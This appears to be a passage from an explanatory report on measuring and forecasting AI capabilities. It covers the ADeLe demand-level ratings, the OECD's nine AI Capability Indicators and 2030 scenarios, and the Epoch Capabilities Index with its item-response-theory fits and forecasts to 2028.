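Zhou and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no ratings with levels. In their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), each test question, or item, has a level from 0 (no demand) to "5+" on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, attention and "mind modelling" (working out what other people think and feel). Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life.

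The remaining two scales measure what makes an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Atypicality is how unusual the item is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume is how much work the item contains. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical skill. A separate score from 0 to 100 measures how hard the answer is to guess.

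The levels are supposed to reflect how many people could solve an item. An item is at level L if L is the lowest number for which a random group of 10^L people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can solve it. (The paper has "highest" instead of lowest, which must be a slip, because a larger group always has a better chance.) If a share p of people can solve the item, the condition is

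1 − (1 − p)^(10^L) ≥ 0.95

and it implies these ranges:

| Level | Group size | Share of people who can solve the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |

Zhou and colleagues got the factor of ten from education statistics. On the knowledge scales, the levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. They extended the factor to the other scales as a rule of thumb and left proper calibration to future work.

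One of the paper's examples suggests that the calibration is off. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. According to the paper, this may be level 4 on mind modelling, which would mean that at most three people in a thousand could solve it. Most children can by the age of five. The levels are meant to be comparable across scales, with level 6 twice as demanding as level 3. Until someone has tested the items on people, it is safer to read the levels as a ranking within each scale.

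### Ratings by a language model

The items came from 20 benchmarks, mostly published at AI conferences in 2024, and covered 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 items and removed those that seemed faulty, ambiguous or hard to grade, which left 16,108. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated each remaining item on all 18 scales, using written rubrics with three sample items for each level, which produced 289,944 ratings. The human raters in the study took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale, so one person would have needed 2,900 to 5,800 hours to do all the ratings.

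To check GPT-4o's work, five of the researchers rated 50 items for each scale, with three people on every item. They discussed any item on which their ratings were two or more levels apart, and settled the rest by majority vote. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings for an item, and σ² is the variance expected if raters picked levels at random, which is 35/12 for six levels. Average agreement was 0.83 among the human raters before discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the human consensus. Researchers usually count values above 0.7 as good agreement.

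But the usual formula for the index would still have given GPT-4o 0.83 if it had been wrong by exactly one level on every item. So its ratings tend to be close to the human ones, but they could easily be a level off. The ratings don't seem to depend on using one company's model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached an agreement of 0.83, and its ratings were about as useful as GPT-4o's for predicting results. A much smaller Llama model from Meta reached 0.74, and its ratings predicted results less well.

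### From answers to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues gave the items to 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four small DeepSeek models. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they looked at each level in turn and used only the items whose demands on all other scales were no higher than that level. They calculated the share of these items that the model got right, then fitted a falling S-curve, which they call a characteristic curve:

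P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

In this formula, d is the demand level, k sets how steeply the success rate falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers instead calculate ability as the area under the curve, which gives almost the same number. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model in the study, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. If k were 0.6, it would get 69% of items right at level 3 and 40% at level 5.

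The main advantage of this estimate is that it doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard items. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural-science items right and has an estimated ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 item to the test would lower the model's average score below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

The method doesn't isolate each ability completely. A level-4 science item can also demand level-4 reasoning and still count towards the science estimate, so a model that reasons poorly may appear to know less science than it does.

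The 18 estimates together make up a model's ability profile, which anyone can compare with the demands of a task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same study, illustrate this with four scales:

| Scale | Model's ability | Task's demand |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 |

The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Its high ability on the third scale does not make up for this. An average would hide the problem, since the model's mean ability of 2.25 is well above the mean demand of 1.25. The profile also shows that the model needs more of the second ability, and that improving the other three would make little difference.

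The *Nature* version gives a real example, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters and abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where a typical item demands 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. It scores 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, where demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both scores are consistent with the model's ability profile, which describes how much reasoning it can manage. People have cited results like the first as proof that language models can reason and results like the second as proof that they can't.

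### Model size and reasoning training

The profiles suggest that different kinds of development improve different abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and, to the researchers' surprise, at mind modelling. Even a DeepSeek model with only 7 billion parameters showed these gains.

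Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from the test conditions, because they could write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per answer and the other models only 2,000. The model families also differ in more than their reasoning training, so the comparison can't show exactly how much that training contributed.

Increasing model size brought diminishing returns in both the Llama and DeepSeek families, where the largest model was only marginally more able than the next largest. This finding is more informative on an ability scale than it would be in percentage scores, because percentage gains shrink near 100% anyway. However, it covers only two model families and concerns parameter count, which is only one part of training compute.

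Measuring knowledge and reasoning separately helps forecasters because the two can improve for different reasons. Much larger models should bring broader knowledge first, while better reasoning training should bring gains in mathematics and logic. A combined score mixes the two, and its past trend may reflect a blend of causes that won't continue in the same proportions.

### Benchmarks that test something else

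Researchers can also use the ratings to check a benchmark's construct validity without running any model on it. Zhou and colleagues require the benchmark to be both sensitive and specific. It is sensitive to an ability if its items have an average demand of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1 on that scale, so that they cover a range of levels. It is specific if the average demand is below 2 on every scale it does not claim to measure.

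None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both conditions, and six were not sensitive to any ability. The questions in the Civil Service Examination benchmark, which is meant to test logical reasoning, varied widely only in how much knowledge of the applied and social sciences they required. TimeQA and TempReason, two tests of reasoning about time, varied mainly in how much everyday knowledge they required. The researchers conclude that MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, largely measures whether a model can pick the right details out of a patient's notes.

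The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and MedCalcBench's average demand for attention is exactly at one of them, 2.0. A mathematics test whose items were all at level 4 would also fail the sensitivity condition, even though it would plainly test mathematics.

Such a test would still be awkward for forecasters, because its score would change quickly only while models' ability was near 4. Scores on a test with items at every level would rise more gradually for the same growth in ability. Demand ratings could show whether narrow tests explain some of the plateaus and late bursts in the Vienna group's map.

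### Predicting success on new items

To test whether demand levels help predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained assessors, programs that estimate the chance that a particular model will solve a particular item. The first uses only the 18 demand levels and the guessability number as input, and combines the predictions of many decision trees. They compared it with two others that use the question's text. One is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for this task, and the other uses GloVe, an older technique that turns words into lists of numbers.

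The assessors were scored on AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Blind guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the model's average score for every item. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. It is zero when the two rates match at every level, so that the model solves, for example, exactly 70% of the items to which the assessor gives a 70% chance.

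| Items to predict | Demand levels: AUROC | Demand levels: calibration error | Trained Llama: AUROC | GloVe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | about the same | – |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 | lower | lower |

The last row is the most relevant to real use, where tasks rarely resemble those in a test. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the assessor ranks a success above a failure in three pairs out of four, which is useful but far from certain. On new tasks its lead over the trained Llama model is just 0.02, so the paper's phrase "supremacy in predictive power" seems too strong. But the assessor needed only about four seconds on a laptop processor for each model, compared with around 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. People can also see which demands the assessor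 used.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker results on new benchmarks. The 63 tasks don't cover all combinations of demands, and there are too few very hard items to challenge the best models. Both problems can be fixed in principle. A third possibility is that some benchmarks are hard in ways that none of the 18 scales captures. If so, adding more items of the same kind would not help.

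### ADeLe as a basis for forecasts

Researchers train an assessor on the past answers of one existing model, such as GPT-4o. It can predict whether that model will solve a new item, but it cannot forecast which items a model from 2028 will solve. ADeLe's ability profile is more promising for forecasting progress.

The abilities estimated in a model's profile depend only on its own answers and the demand ratings, so testing a new model doesn't change earlier estimates. Forecasters should value this stability, because progress is hard to measure on a scale that changes whenever the group of models does. Many other methods infer abilities from the results of a whole group. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies that used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. One found three factors behind language models' results and the other found one.

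That independence is limited because the ratings still depend on the language model that assigns them. A stricter future annotator could shift every level, so researchers would need to re-rate the old items before comparing old and new profiles.

The scales also have no upper limit, so in theory they cannot saturate, but in practice they are limited by a shortage of hard items. The rubrics stop at "5+", Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few good items reach that level, and o1, the best model in the study, already got 84.3% of the whole set right. Some estimated abilities are above 5, and these rely on extending the fitted curve past the available items. To make the curves fall at all, the researchers added an artificial point with a success rate of zero at level 20 and gave it half the total weight, so an estimate of 6 or 7 depends heavily on that assumption.

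What the study lacks most is dates. Suppose someone had profiles of the leading model for every quarter since 2023. A forecaster could rate the demands of a job, extend the trend in each ability, and read off when every ability would reach the required level. Here is an invented example for a task with two demands:

| Ability | Level at the start of 2025 | Growth per year | Task's demand | Year in which ability meets demand |
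|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.0 | 0.5 | 5 | 2027 |
| Identifying relevant information | 3.0 | 0.25 | 4 | 2029 |

The forecast would be 2029, because the slower-improving ability would not reach the level the task requires until then, and even then the model would succeed only about half the time. A trend in a single combined score could not show that one ability was delaying success. But if the true demand for identifying relevant information were 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast would move to 2031, and GPT-4o's ratings may well be wrong by that much.

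The *Nature* study does not contain such a series. It groups models by family and size, and its dated OpenAI versions run only from June 2023 to December 2024. Its data and code are public, so others could extend the study by running newer models on the same items. It would be harder to write enough items at levels 6, 7 and 8 to measure models much stronger than o1.

### The OECD's nine indicators

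ADeLe covers only text questions whose answers a program can check. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed its AI Capability Indicators to cover nearly everything people do, including physical work. It released them as a beta version in June 2025, after about five years of development.

Two of the nine OECD indicators, handling objects and robotic intelligence, concern physical work. The other seven are vision, language, creativity, social interaction, problem solving, knowledge (including learning and memory), and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), which is grouped with critical thinking. Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 represents problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 represents all aspects of the corresponding human ability.

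According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The group wanted to base every level on formal tests that both people and AI systems had taken, but no such tests exist for much of what the scales cover, including most of social interaction and creativity. The experts therefore used the evidence they could find, such as benchmarks, competitions and studies of single systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgment.

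The published ratings describe the best AI systems of November 2024. Language, creativity, knowledge and vision are at level 3, and the other five scales are at level 2. OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that the ratings cluster partly because of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so the ratings were bound to fall in the middle. The level 2 ratings for problem solving and handling objects therefore don't show that AI was equally advanced in both.

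The experts also treated the same weakness inconsistently across scales. Language models are supposed to stop inventing facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge, which should help prevent this, already appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD accepts that later versions may have to reconcile the two scales.

A set of ratings draws on different systems. Creativity is at level 3 because AlphaZero, Google's program for board games, found strategies that surprised experts, although the overview puts typical language models at level 2. In social interaction, GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2, GPT-4o for its memory of conversations and AIBO for having a body and some basic perception. No single system has all the rated abilities, so AI that can do a job requiring several of them at once may be further off than the ratings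 suggest.

The OECD gives two different rules for earning a level. The overview requires a system to show "most aspects" of the level reliably, while the methods chapter requires all of them. Language models got a 3 for language despite weak analytical reasoning, invented facts and an inability to learn as they go. Under the stricter rule, they would presumably have stayed at 2.

The scales give forecasters a clearer target. The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a definition of human-level general intelligence. This is more demanding than definitions based on economically valuable work because it also covers robots, but forecasters who adopt it can at least identify which of the nine abilities they disagree about.

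Like Tolan and colleagues, the OECD has also studied jobs. In 2026 it compared the nine ratings with the requirements of occupations and produced a "capability gap" for each occupation, as a guide to how AI might affect work over the next five to ten years. A small gap means that AI is close to meeting the occupation's requirements. The OECD notes that whether employers then use AI also depends on regulation, changes within organisations and social choices.

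### Four scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, uses the indicators to describe four possible futures. Progress could stall, as it did for the speed of passenger aircraft after 1960, slow, as it did for the discovery of antibiotics, continue, as in Moore's law, or accelerate, as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing did.

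| Indicator | November 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030: slows | 2030: continues | 2030: accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
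| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The paper assigns no probabilities. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants with uneven progress. In one, "Forgetful AI", weak memory holds back social interaction and problem solving even though creativity and vision advance.

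The levels in the table are hypothetical rather than extrapolated from past ratings, because only one set of ratings existed. For their numerical projections, Hobbs and colleagues used a different measure, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The indicators usefully translate a scenario into terms that a minister can understand, but they aren't evidence for any of the scenarios.

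The starting point was also out of date. The paper considers evidence up to October 2025 and gives each indicator's "change from 2025", but its starting ratings date from November 2024, when the experts had seen only a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. The OECD had planned a first update for early 2026, followed by monthly expert surveys, but the working paper published that February still relied on the old ratings.

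Whole levels are also coarse. Five of the nine indicators have the same value in 2030 whether progress slows or stalls, so someone who watched only those five might not know by then which had happened.

### Levels from experts and levels from items

ADeLe and the OECD indicators use similar words and numbers for different things. A 5 on an ADeLe scale is the level of an item that perhaps one person in 10,000 can solve, and an ability can be higher than 5. The OECD scales end at 5, which represents the full range of a human ability. A model with an ADeLe ability of 4 in mind modelling can solve half of the written puzzles at that level. The same model could have a 2 on the OECD's social interaction scale without contradiction, because that scale also covers having a body, keeping a stable identity and responding to people in real time.

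ADeLe's numbers are much easier to check than the OECD's ratings. Anyone can rerun the items, question a particular rating or replace GPT-4o with another annotator. ADeLe also reports results in fractions of a level, which makes slow progress visible. Critics of an OECD rating have to dispute how the experts interpreted a paragraph-long description. The experts also knew the state of AI when they wrote the levels, so the scale may partly reflect what people in 2024 thought would be hard.

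Experts, however, can consider evidence that doesn't fit into test items, such as a robot arm working only when the factory floor is tidy. Zhou and colleagues had to leave out tasks with long answers or several valid ones because a program could not grade them reliably. Much office work involves such tasks, so Zhou and colleagues' ability estimates are probably least informative about the kinds of work on which models failed in Epoch AI's trial.

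The two approaches could be combined for language, reasoning and knowledge. The OECD's experts could define each level by a set of rated items and use test results to determine AI's rating, which would also make frequent updates easier. The OECD plans to identify levels that lack good tests and to begin developing some in 2027. Nothing comparable exists yet for physical work. To forecast when robots could look after frail people in their own homes, a forecaster has only the experts' levels, and even the "accelerates" scenario puts manipulation and robotic intelligence no higher than level 4 by 2030.

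## One scale from many benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index

GPT-4, as released in March 2023, solved 92% of GSM8K's word problems but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems for talented high-school students. In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 91% of the competition problems and 27% of the much harder problems in FrontierMath. Neither GSM8K nor FrontierMath can measure how far AI progressed between the two models, because GSM8K is too easy for GPT-5 and FrontierMath is too hard for GPT-4.

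Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 such benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Their method uses existing scores, so no model has to be retested. Epoch AI has since turned the method into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it runs independently and updates with new results. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

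### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes D. A model whose capability equals D should score 50%. C is a latent capability score, which researchers cannot observe directly and infer from many results. The S-curve σ is the link function, the assumed curve that converts capability into an expected score.

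Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o should score σ(3 × −0.43), or 22%, and GPT-5 should score σ(3 × 0.45), or 79%. Other invented benchmarks would show the same difference in capability quite differently:

| Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 3 | 22% | 79% |
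| 2.2 | 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 4.0 | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Real benchmarks also differ in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. The two are equally difficult, but going from a score of 20% to 80% takes an increase of about 35 index points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but it stops being useful sooner.

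The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Testers apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question because many developers publish only total scores. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

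### How shared models connect the tests

Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 75% on a hard one, and a model released between them scores 90% on the easy test and 25% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the logit of each score is the model's capability minus the test's difficulty. The old model is then level with the easy test, the middle model is 2.2 units above the easy test and 1.1 below the hard one, and the new model is 1.1 above the hard one. The new model is therefore 2.2 + 1.1 + 1.1 = 4.4 units above the old one.

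In practice the slopes are unknown too, so linking two benchmarks requires at least two models tested on both, preferably with scores well away from 0% and 100%. In an early dataset that Epoch AI published for three of the benchmarks, five models had results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. This link is weak because the scores show which test is harder but give little information about how much harder, so estimating the difference requires other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. The current index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

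Even perfect data would not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences stay the same. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with temperatures in Celsius, the zero is arbitrary, so a model with 150 points is not "15% better" than one with 130.

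Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Fitting the formula meant estimating 253 numbers, so there were roughly five scores for each. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores on average.

### A faster pace since 2024

The fit uses no release dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rises steadily over time. From 2023 to late 2025, the estimated capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues added the sparser data from before 2023, the estimated rate fell to 0.42 units a year.

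Slower early progress could explain the lower rate. To check whether the pace changed, the researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint in April 2024, with gains of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the public index with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The estimated break was again in April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. But only 17 models had set records, so the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines scored better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how strongly the comparison penalises extra parameters. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gradually steepens.

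Epoch AI connects the faster pace with reasoning models, but the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The method used to estimate the break may explain the gap. In a later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Record-setting reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others, and the reasoning line began almost 5 points above the other one. The lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that requires the two lines to meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so it would put the break several months too early even if nothing had changed before September.

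In April 2026, Epoch AI reported an acceleration on three of four measures. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a straight line fit the results best. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a real acceleration.

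### An alarm for sudden acceleration

If AI systems took over much of AI research, progress might speed up abruptly, and governments would want to know quickly. To test whether their method could give a warning, Ho and colleagues simulated models and benchmarks, made capability grow faster from a chosen date, and measured how long the two-line fit took to detect the change. When noise was moderate and the acceleration applied to all models, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

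On average, the alarm also went off in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, though the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the alarm never misses a real doubling. An alarm then raises that chance only to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. The change in April 2024 narrowly failed to set off the alarm, because the pace rose by a factor of 1.95 and their rule requires at least 2. Better evidence for that change came later, as record scores kept rising at the faster pace well into 2026.

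### Separating better methods from more compute

Capability rises because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods, usually at the same time. Ho and colleagues separate the two with the equation

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability improves as compute grows, and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared smaller and larger models within the same family, trained with the same methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, had enough results, and the average k was 0.168. The researchers then used k to calculate b for each record-setting model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore shrinks each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

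The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k. The fourth column shows the gain from compute if it grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for leading language models:

| Family | k | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
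| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

In every row the two gains add up to nearly 0.6, close to the observed rate. The data establish the total fairly well, but not the split between compute and methods. If compute contributes less, methods must have contributed more. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest change in k multiplies the result. Ho and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 gives such a low k, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

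Their other methods do not narrow the range. Estimating k from all models with known compute suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 2.7-fold a year, but that k is probably too high, because larger models also tend to be newer and use better methods. A regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold. The researchers also looked directly for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, and found reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold. Comparing models released close together can give absurd annual rates. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would be a 244 million-fold reduction at an annual rate.

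The division matters if compute growth slows. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the yearly gain in capability would fall to about 0.51 units with the k from Llama 3.1 and to 0.44 with the k from Llama 2. Both figures assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate with less compute for experiments, which is doubtful. The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to check this.

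### The forecast to October 2028

Ho and colleagues extended the trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4. That is twice as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4o. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. A similar forecast from September 2024, which they chose as the hardest test, would have been slightly too low a year later because of reasoning models.

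To compare the forecast with later results, it has to be converted to the present scale. The two reference models are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart in the index, so one unit is about 23.8 points. This conversion reproduces the September 2026 scores of the paper's 15 other example models to within 2.5 points. On the present scale, the forecast is about 192 points for October 2028, and the line leading there can be checked against the records so far:

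| Date | Forecast line | Actual record | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 154 | 153 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| March 2026 | 157 | 159 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| June 2026 | 161 | 162 | Claude Fable 5 |
| October 2026 | 165 | 169 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |

The October record comes from Mantell and Stewart, and the others come from Epoch AI's September dataset. After a year, the best models were three to four points, or about three months, ahead of the forecast. They were also within the range of 163 to 173 points that Epoch AI's newer trend gave for mid-October. That trend reaches 195 points if extended to October 2028.

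These differences are small compared with the index's uncertainty. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to more than five months of progress. Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI refits all models and benchmarks together whenever new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the data for the April 2024 analysis, but slightly behind it by September 2026.

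### One number for many skills

Some models' specialities show up as errors in the formula's predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Another analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension that distinguishes models with strong coding but weaker vision and mathematics.

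Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot describe a model fully, but they chose it for simplicity and point out that it still predicts most benchmark scores well. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 160. GPT-6 Astra scores six points higher in mathematics than in software engineering, a gap that thus corresponds to about five months of general progress. A forecaster interested in one field should use that field's index where possible, although a model can get a score on it with informative results on only two benchmarks.

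### Where the intervals come from

Most uses of the index rely on the size of the differences between scores, which is the aspect most open to challenge. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as first, second and third place in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts, so going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. Benchmark results can support a ranking of models, but the intervals between them depend on the link function.

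Suppose the record on one benchmark is 50% in the first year, 80% in the second and 95% in the third. With a straight line as the link function, the second gain in capability is half as large as the first. With the S-curve, the gains are 1.39 and 1.56 divided by the slope, so the second is slightly larger. Whether progress slowed down or sped up therefore depends on the assumed link function.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, to their full dataset. It explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The two did similarly well at predicting scores left out of the fit, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

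Even if the S-curve fitted perfectly, the scale could be stretched without changing any prediction. Define K = e^C and H = e^D. The formula then becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + H^α)

GPT-4o has a K of 5.9 and GPT-5 has a K of 14.2, and they still score 22% and 79% on the invented benchmark from before. But a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in C is growth of 73% a year in K. A chart of C would show a straight line and a chart of K would show an exponential curve, and we couldn't use any benchmark result to choose between them. Capability has no natural unit because we have no theory that determines which steps are equal, as physical theory does for temperature.

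Epoch AI replies in its FAQ that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This is hard to test, and people's impressions do not clearly support it. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4 was 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 was 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 less of a surprise, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Epoch AI also concedes much of the objection by adding that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. One of these is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, which appeared to double with every five points when the index launched.

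The intervals do have a meaning within a single benchmark. If the S-curve fits the benchmark, a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds of success on it by the same factor. A year's progress of 14 points triples the odds on WeirdML and multiplies them by 19 on ARC-AGI. These factors are useful for describing progress on those two tests, but they differ so much that we can infer little from them about capability in general.

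### Tests that change along with the models

Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard but not impossible for current models, and tend to test skills those models are starting to show. Of the paper's benchmarks, 22 came out after the estimated break on 8 April 2024, and many of these test mathematics, coding or multi-step work. Reasoning models are particularly good at such tasks, so the index may have sped up partly because the benchmarks changed.

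Suppose models have always improved twice as fast in reasoning as in knowledge. If the older tests mostly require knowledge and the newer ones mostly require reasoning, the index will rise twice as fast once the newer tests replace the older ones, even though models are improving no faster at either skill. Each benchmark's slope can't correct for this, because a single capability score can't represent two skills that grow at different rates.

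Ho and colleagues ran two checks that bear on the choice of benchmarks. In the first, they removed benchmarks at random 100 times, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the trials. This makes it unlikely that a few odd tests produced the upward trend, but random removal doesn't, on average, change the balance between old and new tests. In the second, they compared benchmarks on which a major developer had reported a score with those on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is two to three months of progress and could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against heavy gaming of the tests, but the comparison covers only 19 benchmarks, all from 2024 or later, so it can't show how old tests differ from new ones.

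The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 fits both explanations. A single test with fixed tasks should show none if the acceleration came from a changing set of tests, or if developers really did speed up progress but only in the skills they trained for. Either way, forecasters should hesitate to apply the faster pace to work that differs from what developers train for and test.

There are also reasons to change the tests. Harder professional work probably requires more reasoning, and an index that kept testing grade-school arithmetic and common sense would have stopped measuring anything useful. But if the tests change, the index's growth rate measures progress towards a changing set of goals.

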